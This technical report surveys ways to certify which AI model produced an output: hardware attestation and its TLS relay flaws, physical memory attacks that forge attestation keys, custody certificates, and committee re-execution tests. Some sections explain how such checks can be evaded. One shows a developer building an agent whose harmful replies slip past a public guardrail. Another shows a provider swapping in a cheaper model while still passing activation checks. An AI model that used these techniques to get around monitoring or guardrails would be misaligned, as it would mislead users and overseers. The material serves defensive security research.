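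### Software that outsiders can rebuild

Researchers can use a logged hash to identify which release to examine, but they still have to work out what that release does. Hess and colleagues found that outsiders could not rebuild Meta's virtual machines from public source code. Someone at Meta compiled one component, the virtual firmware, by hand, and the deployment system fetched the finished file from internal storage. The auditors concluded that a single engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's security staff would probably never discover.

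Meta has since automated its builds and made them record which source code each program came from, which makes it harder for one employee to tamper with a program alone. But outsiders still depend on Meta's records, and the auditors counted the problem as partly resolved. Until the builds are reproducible, researchers must search the finished programs for a backdoor that could be as small as one changed instruction.

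### Freshness

A hardware report that contains nothing from the client could be months old. Before the audit, WhatsApp's reports contained a hash of the server's public key but no nonce from the client. An attacker who once extracted the matching private key from a machine running the genuine software could have saved the key and the report, then used them to impersonate that machine from an ordinary server. Phones would have accepted the old report and sent their messages to that server for as long as they accepted the software. Trail of Bits points out that compromising a machine once, under controlled conditions, is much easier than repeatedly compromising a live service.

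Meta now puts a random value from the client's opening message into every report. The security researcher Muhammad Usama Sardar objects that this does not make the evidence fresh, because the value belongs to the connection protocol and is not a separate attestation nonce (Sardar, 2026, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, message to an IETF mailing list). Still, an honest client draws a new value for each connection, so a stored report should no longer pass.

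A related flaw involved old firmware. The phone read the firmware's version from the report, but compromised firmware could put any number there. The phone now checks that number against AMD's certificate for the signing key, which depends on the firmware version.

Even a fresh report does not show who owns the processor. Hess and colleagues noted that people could download keys extracted from AMD processors, and that AMD still issued seven-year certificates for those chips. WhatsApp would have accepted reports signed with those keys. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log, so outsiders can look for processors that should not be listed. The auditors rated this a partial fix, and Meta said it planned to add a cryptographic check.

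A third party examining a saved certificate has a harder problem, because they did not choose the nonce and someone who later stole the machine's signing key could have backdated the certificate. An independent timestamp, like the one in the grant-evaluation design described earlier, would show that the certificate existed before a given date.

### A connection that ends in the attested machine

Many systems attach the hardware report to TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server exchange random values and public keys and derive shared secrets. With "intra-handshake" attestation, the server sends its report during the handshake. The client needs assurance that the machine described in the report is also the machine at the other end of the connection.

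Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested whether existing methods provide this assurance. They modelled attested connections under TLS 1.3 in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol while assuming that the underlying cryptography is sound. The property they tested was, for every report e,

client accepts e with secret s, and machine issues e with secret s′ ⟹ s = s′

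If the secrets could differ, the client might be sharing its secret with someone other than the attested machine.

The researchers applied this test to three secrets that arise in turn: the shared secret from which both sides derive their keys, the key that encrypts the rest of the handshake, and the key that encrypts the data, such as prompts and replies. The third matters most because it depends on the handshake up to the point where the server has authenticated itself. A method that protects a later secret also protects the earlier ones.

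The table gives the results from *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026), an IETF draft from August. The draft corrects the March message, which said that every method failed even for the first secret. The "early exporter" is a value that both sides derive from the client's opening message.

| What the hardware report includes | Where Sardar found it | First shared secret | Handshake key | Data key |
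|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Separate attestation nonce | No named product | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Server's public key | No named product | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a demonstration by the Confidential Computing Consortium | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Early exporter, alone or with an attestation nonce | No named product | Holds | Fails | Fails |
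| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A draft IETF standard | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| The researchers' proposed fix | No named product | Holds | Holds | Fails |

A report that contains only a nonce is valid on any connection, so an intermediary could pass off a genuine machine's report as its own without stealing anything. If the report also covers the server's public key, the intermediary needs the matching private key to do this.

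GCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, describes this second situation, in which an attacker must first extract the key through physical access, a side channel (clues such as timing) or a flaw in how the processor runs instructions speculatively. Sardar and colleagues add that a software bug could leak the key, and that an operator who supplies it from outside the machine might keep a copy.

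Much of the disagreement about the finding is over whether a design may assume that the private key stays secret. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for showing which organisation owns an attested machine, makes that assumption except where an attacker has physical access. It therefore rates a report that covers the server's certificate as robust and one that covers only a nonce as weak. In Sardar and colleagues' model, the key can leak, and every method based on the public key then fails to protect the data. Kolga, who works on confidential computing at Google Cloud, and Albers also treat the key as the main danger in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (2026).

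The vulnerability has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 2.5 to 5.9 for several recent attacks on the processors. Sardar concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for this, because an attacker may need one of those processor attacks to obtain the key.

### Does the finding apply to WhatsApp?

Sardar lists Meta's system as vulnerable and puts it in the weakest category, where the report contains only a nonce, but the catalogue entry names only Cocos AI. The classification also conflicts with two descriptions of Meta's system. Hess and colleagues found a hash of the public key in its reports even before Meta added the nonce, and Meta's white paper, revised on October 20, 2026, describes a report that covers both. An attacker would therefore need the machine's private key.

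The October revision does not adopt the stronger method that Sardar recommends. Its description of the connection includes the public key and the client's nonce, but no value derived from the completed handshake, so an attacker with the private key could still relay a connection. However, Meta's machines create a new key pair for each connection and the report contains that connection's nonce, so the attacker would have to extract the key during the handshake. That is much harder than stealing a key once, which was enough before the audit.

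The audit did not report the relay problem. According to Sardar, Hess clarified that the review had used no formal methods, and Sardar presents the new findings as evidence of the value of formal methods. Even so, Trail of Bits recommends in its blog post attesting a value derived from the handshake record, which is close to Sardar's remedy.

### How vendors and the IETF responded

The researchers first notified a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI acknowledged the problem publicly in February 2026 and issued an advisory in March, but had no patch when the catalogue entry appeared. Edgeless Systems published its own advisory in July. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project declared its demonstration code vulnerable and archived it, and the draft standard in the table was withdrawn by its authors. Sardar's timeline, which runs to the end of July, lists no response from Meta.

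Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, published a reply called *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*. The company accepts the finding but says the flaw affects one way of binding attestation to a connection, not confidential computing as a whole. Anjuna has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the formal results support it, since they concern attestation during the handshake.

An IETF working group called SEAT is now handling the matter. According to Sardar (2026), who argued for creating it, SEAT is the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. In August it was considering competing proposals. Two of them keep attestation in the handshake and add a second attestation afterwards, and Sardar reports that both remain vulnerable. A third uses attestation only after the handshake, when both sides have the final keys. Sardar, who is one of the third proposal's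 authors, believes it can protect the data key.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another remedy that requires no change to the application. During the handshake, the server generates a temporary secret y and sends the public value Y = g^y. The hardware evidence includes

b = H(server role, group, Y)

where "group" names the mathematical setting of the key exchange. The client computes the same hash from the Y it received, so evidence made for another connection does not match. The system must also make sure that Y came from a program inside the protected machine, and it therefore attests only values that belong to an active local connection.

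### When the attested program is inadequate

Even if all of these assumptions hold, the attested program may not be good enough for its purpose. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) show this with their own system in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They consider an AI agent that a developer runs for other people, such as a Telegram bot. The developer says that a guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false output, checks every reply. Users cannot see whether it does, and the developer does not want to reveal the agent's instructions.

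Jin and colleagues put the guardrail and the agent in a protected environment. A public program containing the guardrail starts first, and the hardware measures it. That program then loads the private agent, passes the user's message x to it and applies the guardrail. The signed evidence contains the program's measurement and Hash(x, r), where r is the reply. A user who has the public code can confirm that this guardrail ran before this reply went out, without learning anything about the agent.

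In their tests, verification failed, as it should, every time they changed the guardrail's code, the attestation or the reply. Protection slowed responses by about a third, and producing the evidence took another tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic unprotected one, mainly because the protected environment needs more memory.

The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, and the guardrail's model ran on outside services, so the attestation identifies the code that called them but not the models that answered. The prototype also used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon's hypervisor takes the measurements. Users must therefore trust the company that hosts the machine, and avoiding that trust is one of the main reasons to use attested hardware.

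A guardrail that runs correctly can still make mistakes. The content filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe examples in the test. Any unsafe reply it missed would still have come with a valid proof. A fact-checking tool caught 81% of false statements but also rejected 39% of true ones.

The guardrail's code has to be public so that users can recognise its measurement. A dishonest developer can therefore study the code and design an agent whose harmful replies get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a genuine proof. They warn against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

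The private agent could also attack the guardrail directly if the public program let it run commands inside the protected environment. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the developer's contribution to text prompts, which the program never executes as code. They also want users to insist on guardrails that the research community has tested and recommends. Most users couldn't judge a guardrail from its source code, so they would be trusting that community as well as the hardware.

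## What happens when an attacker can touch the machine?

An attacker with physical access to a server can extract its attestation keys and use them to sign false reports that pass every check a client makes. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks on protected memory, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each needed less than $1,000 of equipment.

Physical access matters more for certifying outputs than for most uses of trusted hardware. A company that rents a confidential virtual machine mainly fears hackers and the cloud's staff, few of whom can reach the server. A user who wants proof of which model answered is worried about the provider, which may own the server and be able to open it at any time. The provider also has a motive to cheat, because doing so saves money on every request.

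The chip makers do not claim to stop such an owner. Their chips encrypt memory, so someone who removes the memory modules cannot read the data elsewhere. But Intel and AMD explicitly exclude attacks in which someone attaches a device to the running machine, according to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025). *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's design, lists the hardware's host among the parties a user has to trust.

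### The three attacks

All three attacks use an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module and can observe or redirect the traffic between them. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Intel chips | SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon | SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon | SGX and TDX on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 |
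| AMD chips | None shown | SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP on Zen 5 |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Result | Extracted SGX attestation keys | Read and changed protected memory | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

The Xeon generations come from Intel's 2025 security announcement, *TEE.fail*. The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the Battering RAM team works. The other two attacks come from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University.

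TEE.fail matters most for AI services because it works against the TDX virtual machines that many of them use. Chuang, Seto and colleagues note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, and that operators of trusted hardware often dismissed physical attacks as laboratory exercises. A hobbyist could carry out the new attack with second-hand parts. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, according to a press account quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but a provider already has that control on its own machines.

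Battering RAM also gets around the fix for an earlier attack, BadRAM. BadRAM made two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, and AMD responded by checking for such duplicates when the machine starts. The Battering RAM device behaves normally during startup and redirects addresses only afterwards (The Hacker News, 2025).

### Why encrypted memory gives secrets away

The attacks share one weakness, which is that the memory encryption is deterministic. In simplified form, the processor stores

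C = E_K(a, m)

where K is a secret key, a the memory address, m the data and C the ciphertext, the encrypted form that travels to the memory module. The formula contains nothing random and nothing that changes over time. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice.

If a memory location holds either "yes" or "no", an observer who cannot decrypt it can still see when its ciphertext returns to an earlier value. Once the observer learns what that ciphertext means, they can read it whenever it reappears. WireTap and TEE.fail used these repetitions to reconstruct secret keys while the processor was using them. Battering RAM used another consequence of the same formula. An old ciphertext is still valid at its old address, so an attacker can put it back and the processor will decrypt it without detecting that the data is out of date.

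Intel once sold a version of SGX for personal computers that avoided this weakness by mixing in a value that changed with every write, so that identical data produced different ciphertexts. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this protection on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel has told them that no microcode update can change the encryption on existing processors, so those chips will always have the weakness.

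### What a stolen key does to a certificate

Chuang and colleagues extracted the certification key, which is used to certify an Intel processor's attestation key, from a TDX machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any report on any computer, without a protected environment. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual.

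A dishonest provider would forge a report with the measurements the user's software expects. Suppose it has published a commitment to a 16-bit model but runs a 4-bit copy on an ordinary server, and a user asks for the capital of Australia. The provider creates a key pair, combines the public key with the user's nonce as the protocol requires, and forges a report containing the combined value and the expected measurements. It then signs the question, the reply and the hash of the 16-bit weights, and the user's software accepts the certificate even though the provider never loaded those weights.

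The certificate also needs evidence about the GPU. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues supplied it without extracting any of NVIDIA's keys, by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own. The client relies on measured software in the virtual machine to confirm that the GPU belongs there, and if the processor report is forged, the client cannot trust that check. The researchers passed NVIDIA's attestation while running two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any protection.

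The result on AMD chips was narrower. Intel's designs keep attestation keys in main memory, as *TEE Anchor* notes, whereas a separate security processor signs AMD's reports. TEE.fail recovered a signing key that a program was using inside an AMD virtual machine, despite a newer feature that hides ciphertexts from the hypervisor. An attacker who extracted the signing key from a program that certifies replies could falsify outputs by signing text from any model and attaching the machine's genuine hardware report.

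### Why the client cannot tell

A valid signature cannot show whether the processor made it or a person with a copy of the key.

The other checks do not help either. A nonce rules out old reports, but a forger who holds the key can sign a new report for each nonce. Requiring recent firmware fails because the forger can write any version number into the report, and on Intel machines the stolen key may come from a processor that was up to date.

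A forger cannot easily hide which processor a certification key came from, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that processor's identifier. Every report forged with the key therefore leads back to the same chip. This helps a client only if it has some outside reason to distrust that chip. Someone who saw reports from many clients might notice one processor apparently doing the work of hundreds, but a single client would not.

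### What revocation can repair

Once a manufacturer learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key's certificate. Clients that check the revocation list will then reject new reports from that chip. But someone has to report the leak, and a provider that extracted the key from its own server has a strong incentive not to. *TEE Anchor* notes that manufacturers may also take time to act on a report, and the WhatsApp audit found that AMD was still certifying chips whose keys had leaked.

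The owner of an Intel machine can also perform a factory reset, which gives the platform a new identity. This solves the problem for an honest owner who has bought a compromised server, but a dishonest owner can repeat the attack on the new key.

Trust in outputs certified before the revocation is harder to restore. A verifier can use an independent timestamp to detect a certificate that a thief has backdated, but must still know when the leak happened. If a server enters service in January and inspectors find an interposer in September, with no record of who installed it or when, every certificate from those nine months is in doubt, even those with accurate timestamps.

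Revocation cannot separate the genuine certificates from that period from the forged ones. The verifier has to discard them all or check each output another way, such as by rerunning the model if the weights and input are still available.

### The makers' answer and the guarded building

Intel says in its announcement that TEE.fail does not change its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD says the same of SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigation. The *AMD SEV-SNP* primer argues that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude them, since they show that nobody should expect this hardware to withstand an attack by its owner.

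Hardware makers can reasonably exclude attackers with physical access when the customer rents from a large cloud company. But Chuang and colleagues object that many services use trusted hardware to avoid having to trust the operator. Their objection applies fully to certified inference on a provider's own servers, because the provider has physical access to the machines and is also the party the certificate is supposed to check.

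The usual defence is that large clouds guard their buildings. *Physical integrity* says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. The survey describes this protection as serious, but notes that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, so only the guards keep an attacker from the keys. An attack inside such a building would involve several people, any of whom might reveal it. The survey quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, as saying that one whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions.

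This argument works for companies with a reputation to lose. The resellers behind the shadow APIs described at the start of this report already sell one model under another's name, and they could keep their servers in a spare room. Guards also do not stop the company that employs them, or a government that can order the company to cooperate in secret.

### Certifying who holds the machine

If safety depends on the building, a client needs to know which building the machine is in, but ordinary attestation does not include the location. Rezabek and colleagues give the example of an AI provider that runs its service on a reputable cloud. The provider knows where its machines are, but its customers cannot confirm this cryptographically. *Physical integrity* makes the same point about Google Cloud's TDX machines. Google publishes their firmware, and anyone could run it on a TDX server in a basement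 and obtain an attestation that looks the same.

Several proposals therefore add a statement of custody, usually tied to the processor's unique identifier. In *TEE Anchor*, for example, an organisation signs a certificate for each processor it owns. The client accepts a machine only if

ID in the hardware report = ID in the owner's certificate

and both signatures are valid. A key stolen from a server in someone's garage carries the garage server's identifier, which the cloud company has never certified, so the client rejects the forged report. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds.

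| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A key that AMD manages for each registered cloud company signs the reports | AMD chips only, and intended for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, or a party acting for it | Intel chips only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance, from Rezabek and colleagues | The cloud company, through a separate security module or a virtual version of one | Reading the module takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and adds another component that can fail |
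| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations that keep a shared register | So far people must verify each processor in person |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation, for Intel, AMD or Arm chips | A prototype |

Intel now ships its scheme with its attestation software. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, describe the format and its limits. An endorsement is only as trustworthy as whoever signs it, and the format has no way to revoke a single endorsement, so clients must wait for it to expire. Intel's tool makes endorsements last five years by default. A cloud company that sold a server after one year could leave the buyer with an endorsement valid for four more years. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes and a factory reset whenever a machine changes hands. *TEE Anchor* lets the organisation publish its own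 revocation list, which avoids the wait.

A custody certificate also doesn't cover what happened before the owner took delivery. If someone extracted a processor's key in the supply chain, the processor's identifier would still be on the owner's list, and reports forged with the key would pass. *TEE Anchor* suggests resetting machines when they enter service, where the hardware allows it.

The larger limitation is that custody helps only if the custodian and the provider are different parties. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a third party that would lose more from a scandal than it could gain by tampering. This is true of a major cloud that rents servers to a small provider, so on this point the small provider can offer stronger evidence than a large company that uses its own data centres. If Google certified custody of the servers that run its Gemini models, the certificate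 would show that the company with a motive to substitute a model also had access to the hardware.

Many blockchain networks had let anyone with a valid attestation join, and *WireTap* advised them to stop. *Physical integrity* found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them.

### Newer attacks, and the prospects for new hardware

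An attack from 2026 produces forged reports without anyone touching the machine. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. AMD derives the signing key for each firmware version from this secret by repeated hashing. For a single layer of firmware, and leaving out a final step, the value for version v is

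s_v = H^(255 − v)(s)

where s is the root secret and the exponent gives the number of times the processor applies the hash. Newer firmware receives a value that has gone through fewer hashes. It can compute the values for older versions, but old firmware cannot work backwards to newer ones. Anyone who has s can compute them all, and can therefore sign a report that claims any firmware version.

AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attacker must first exploit a flaw that the company had already disclosed. The attack does require that flaw, but AMD introduced versioned keys to contain such flaws in old firmware, and Shen and Qin showed that the keys fail to do so on Milan. The attacker must also control the host's software and firmware, as the machine's owner does, so guards at the door do not prevent the attack. AMD's custody key is no safer on these chips, because AMD's system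 delivers it using the compromised key. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so a cautious client could refuse reports from that generation.

Shen and Qin also cite two recent attacks on AMD chips that threaten the running program instead of the keys. Fabricked bypasses SEV-SNP's protections by misrouting traffic inside the processor during startup, and StackWarp can corrupt data or divert a program's execution in a protected virtual machine. AMD's update against StackWarp raises the version number in the report, so clients can require the update. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) describes research in which a malicious host infers data from memory access patterns. This threatens the secrecy of prompts more than the reliability of reports, and Intel says that careful programming inside the virtual machine can prevent it.

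None of these updates fixes deterministic encryption, because that would require a new memory encryption engine in the processor. *TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, calls waiting for such a redesign unrealistic, partly because Intel abandoned the stronger design for its slower performance. A research programme called the Trustless TEE Initiative is instead planning a signing chip that would regenerate its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon rather than store it. Probing tends to destroy these variations. The chip is only one part of the programme, and that part is due to take four years.

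## How can a committee certify a result by running the model again?

To certify a result, committee members each run the same model on the same input, compare their result with the provider's claimed output, and sign that output if the two match. The provider gains nothing by tampering with its own servers, because the members use other machines.

### From a claimed output to a signed certificate

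Suppose again that a user asks for the capital of Australia and receives "Sydney", which the model picked because the random number was 0.83. A committee could certify this reply in five steps.

1. The provider publishes a signed receipt with hashes of the weights, the input and the output, along with the seed and the software it used. It cannot change the claim afterwards.
2. A random draw selects n members from a larger pool. The draw comes after the receipt, because a provider that knew the members in advance could cheat only when its allies were among them.
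3. Each member runs the model again, or checks part of the computation.
4. Each member publishes a hash of its vote mixed with a random value, and reveals both once all the hashes are in. This keeps members from copying one another's votes.
5. If at least t of the n members approve, they sign the receipt, and their signatures become the certificate.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) follows much of this procedure. A coordinating server draws the members with a verifiable random function, which turns the request and the server's secret key into a random number, with a proof that the server calculated it correctly. The server therefore cannot influence the draw. But it makes the draw when the request arrives, so a dishonest server could tell a provider in advance whether it would be safe to cheat.

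Checking a reply takes less work than writing it. The provider has to generate the tokens one at a time, but a committee member already has the whole reply, so it can feed in all the tokens at once and get the model's prediction at every position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of such a pass at three to five times that of ordinary generation.

Wang and colleagues estimate that a check takes far less computation, about 1% of inference, although it accounted for 2.4% of the total delay when they timed a model with 7 billion weights. The gap between the two papers probably comes from how busy the GPU is. A GPU generating a single reply is mostly idle, which makes generation look slow compared with checking. A commercial service generates many replies at once, so its saving is probably nearer the lower range.

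### What the signatures prove

The simplest certificate is a list of t separate signatures. A threshold signature compresses the list into one signature that anyone can check with a single public key. Take a committee of three in which any two members may sign. A setup procedure picks a random line

f(x) = s + ax

where s is the committee's private key, and gives member i only the value f(i). One point does not determine a line, so a single member learns nothing about s. Two points do determine it, and for members 1 and 2 the key works out as s = 2f(1) − f(2). They never need to calculate s itself. To approve a message m, member i publishes σᵢ = H(m)^f(i), and anyone can combine the two values:

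σ = σ₁² / σ₂ = H(m)^(2f(1) − f(2)) = H(m)^s

The result is the signature that s would have produced. For a threshold of t members, a polynomial of degree t − 1 replaces the line.

The combined signature is the same whichever members took part. This keeps it short but hides who approved a false result, so a system that punishes bad votes must record each member's vote separately. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) splits a private key among several parties in this way, but uses it to decrypt disputed prompts and counts the votes individually.

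A certificate of either kind proves that the holders of t keys approved the receipt. If at most b members are dishonest, at least t − b of the approvals are honest. With 14 signatures from a committee of 21 and five dishonest members, at least nine honest members checked the reply. The signatures do not prove that the keys belong to different people, or that anyone ran the model before signing. They also do not show that the answer is true, since every honest member would approve the wrong answer "Sydney" if the model gave it. The next section covers committees of different models, which judge the answer itself.

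### Why honest runs differ

Two honest parties who run the same model on the same input often get different results, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

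A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads. The split depends on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests processed together, so a reply can vary with how many other people are using the service. Karvonen and colleagues note that in models with specialised sub-networks ("experts"), other users' requests can also affect which experts process a token.

The differences are tiny, but choosing a token can magnify them. If the random number falls almost exactly at 0.70, one machine may place it in Canberra's stretch and another in Sydney's. The machines then generate every later token from different text. This also happens without random sampling, when two candidates are nearly tied for the highest probability. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test that ran one input 1,000 times through a large Qwen model, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different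 replies.

A committee that insisted on identical output would therefore reject honest providers. Designers can either make inference exactly repeatable or accept differences small enough to come from rounding.

### Making inference exactly repeatable

EigenAI takes the first approach. Each request specifies the GPU model, the driver version, the random seed and the hash of the software package. Alves and colleagues also replaced some of the GPU's standard routines with their own, which always add numbers in the same order. In their tests, 10,000 runs on H100 GPUs matched bit for bit, and changing the batch size by 20% or running other work on the same GPU did not affect the results. The system ran 1.8% slower than with NVIDIA's standard routines. The researchers also had to turn on memory error correction after faulty memory caused mismatches.

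Results from an A100 and an H100 never matched, so every committee member needs the same type of GPU as the provider, which shrinks the pool of possible members. The comparison covered the model's numerical scores as well as its text, so the text may still have been the same on both chips.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removed that restriction by making every type of GPU perform operations in the same order. Chips can then no longer divide the work in whichever way is fastest for them. On A100s, inference took 58% longer for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 98% longer for one with 8 billion. The method also requires 32-bit numbers, while most services use 16 bits or fewer, so the slowdown compared with ordinary practice would be larger. It also requires a single GPU, which could not hold the biggest models.

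Exact repetition makes disputes easy to settle, since any difference means someone departed from the agreed procedure, but it does not reveal mistakes in the procedure itself. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's inference service that went undetected for weeks and kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens. A committee running the same faulty software would have reproduced the error and certified the replies.

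### Accepting small differences

The second remedy is to compare numbers from inside the model and allow for rounding. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the activations of the model's last layer, from which the model calculates the probabilities of the next token. Large activations are the least sensitive to rounding, so the provider records only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens. A compact encoding reduces each record to 258 bytes.

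A member recomputes the activations and compares them with the record. Computers store these numbers in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent for the size and further digits for the exact value. The member rejects the reply if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ by too much. Honest runs on different GPUs and software produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. When Ong and colleagues secretly added an instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 exponents differed. The test made no errors in their main experiments, but they found it hard to reliably distinguish 8-bit inference from 16-bit.

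A provider can pass this test even when a cheaper model writes the reply. It runs the advertised model once over the finished text and records the activations, which takes much less compute than generating the text with that model. The record is genuine, but it shows only that the advertised model processed the text, not that it chose the words. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect this.

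To close this gap, Karvonen and colleagues check the choice of each token. Their method, Token-DiFR, uses the fact that much inference software chooses tokens by adding random noise to the model's scores. The score for token i becomes

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's own score, T the temperature and gᵢ the noise, which the seed determines. The software picks the token with the highest total. A member who knows the seed can regenerate the same noise, find the token t̂ that should have won, and compare it with the token t* in the reply:

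δ = z(t̂) − z(t*)

In the Australian example, suppose the totals are −0.11 for Sydney, −0.26 for Canberra and −2.60 for Melbourne. An honest provider returns "Sydney", which gives a δ of 0. "Canberra" would give 0.15, which rounding could explain in rare cases, and "Melbourne" would give 2.49, which is strong evidence that the word came from some other process. The member averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs.

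Over 98% of tokens match exactly between honest parties, so a provider has little room to manipulate the text. But a degraded model also picks the right token most of the time, so the test needs many tokens. The table shows results for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, with honest runs on two types of GPU. The score ranges from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect detection) and is calculated using only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches.

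| What the provider changed | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the agreed seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored the weights in 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored intermediate results for earlier tokens in 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A single long reply can therefore be enough to expose 4-bit weights, but subtler changes show up only across many replies. The test missed the temperature change entirely because honest runs on different GPUs already varied so much, but a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the provider and the member used the same type of GPU and software. The provider can also send a compressed record of activations to make the test more sensitive. This record exposed 4-bit weights within about two tokens, but like Ong and colleagues' record, it does not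 show who chose the words.

Someone also has to decide which differences to accept as legitimate. With the Qwen model, switching to another common inference program produced differences as large as some of the deliberate changes did, and Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main baseline. A similar problem arose when they tested five public services running a Llama model. Three differed noticeably from the reference, but two of those used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference.

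False alarms matter because many committee systems fine a provider whose reply fails the test. Wang and colleagues report that their tolerance test detects 99.85% of attacks and wrongly flags 1.9% of honest runs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are false. A single member using this test would flag nearly all of the 100, but also about 188 of the 9,900 honest ones, so almost two-thirds of its alarms would be mistaken. A majority vote helps if members' errors are independent, but much less if the errors share a cause, such as a provider with an unusual but legitimate GPU.

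### How often dishonest members control the committee

A random draw can select a dishonest majority even when most of the pool is honest. Let N be the number of verifiers in the pool, f the number who are dishonest and k the size of the committee, which is odd. The probability of a dishonest majority is

P = Σ C(f, j) · C(N − f, k − j) / C(N, k), summed from j = (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term counts the committees with exactly j dishonest members. For 100 verifiers of whom 30 are dishonest, and a committee of five, the sum covers three, four or five dishonest members:

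P = (9,804,900 + 1,918,350 + 142,506) / 75,287,520 = 15.8%

The last column below shows the simpler calculation, which allows the same verifier to be drawn twice. It is a good approximation when the pool is much larger than the committee.

| Committee size | Dishonest majority | If repeats were possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 1.4% | 2.6% |

If a service certified 10,000 replies a day with committees of 21, a 1.4% chance of a dishonest majority would mean about 140 such committees a day, and their certificates would look like all the others.

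A higher threshold makes false certificates rarer but true ones easier to block. If certification takes 14 of 21 votes instead of 11, the chance of drawing enough dishonest members to certify a false reply falls from 1.4% to about 0.01%. But eight dishonest members can then block an honest reply, and the draw includes at least eight about 26% of the time. EigenAI uses a two-thirds threshold and fines a provider whose reply falls short, so with a small committee it could punish honest providers. Alves and colleagues reduce the risk by drawing committees that represent most of the money at stake.

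Splitting a model among several groups also increases the risk. In Wang and colleagues' system, each group of machines holds some of the model's layers, and a separate committee checks each group's work. With four committees of 21 members, each drawn from a pool like the one above, the chance that at least one has a dishonest majority is 1 − 0.986⁴, or about 5.5%.

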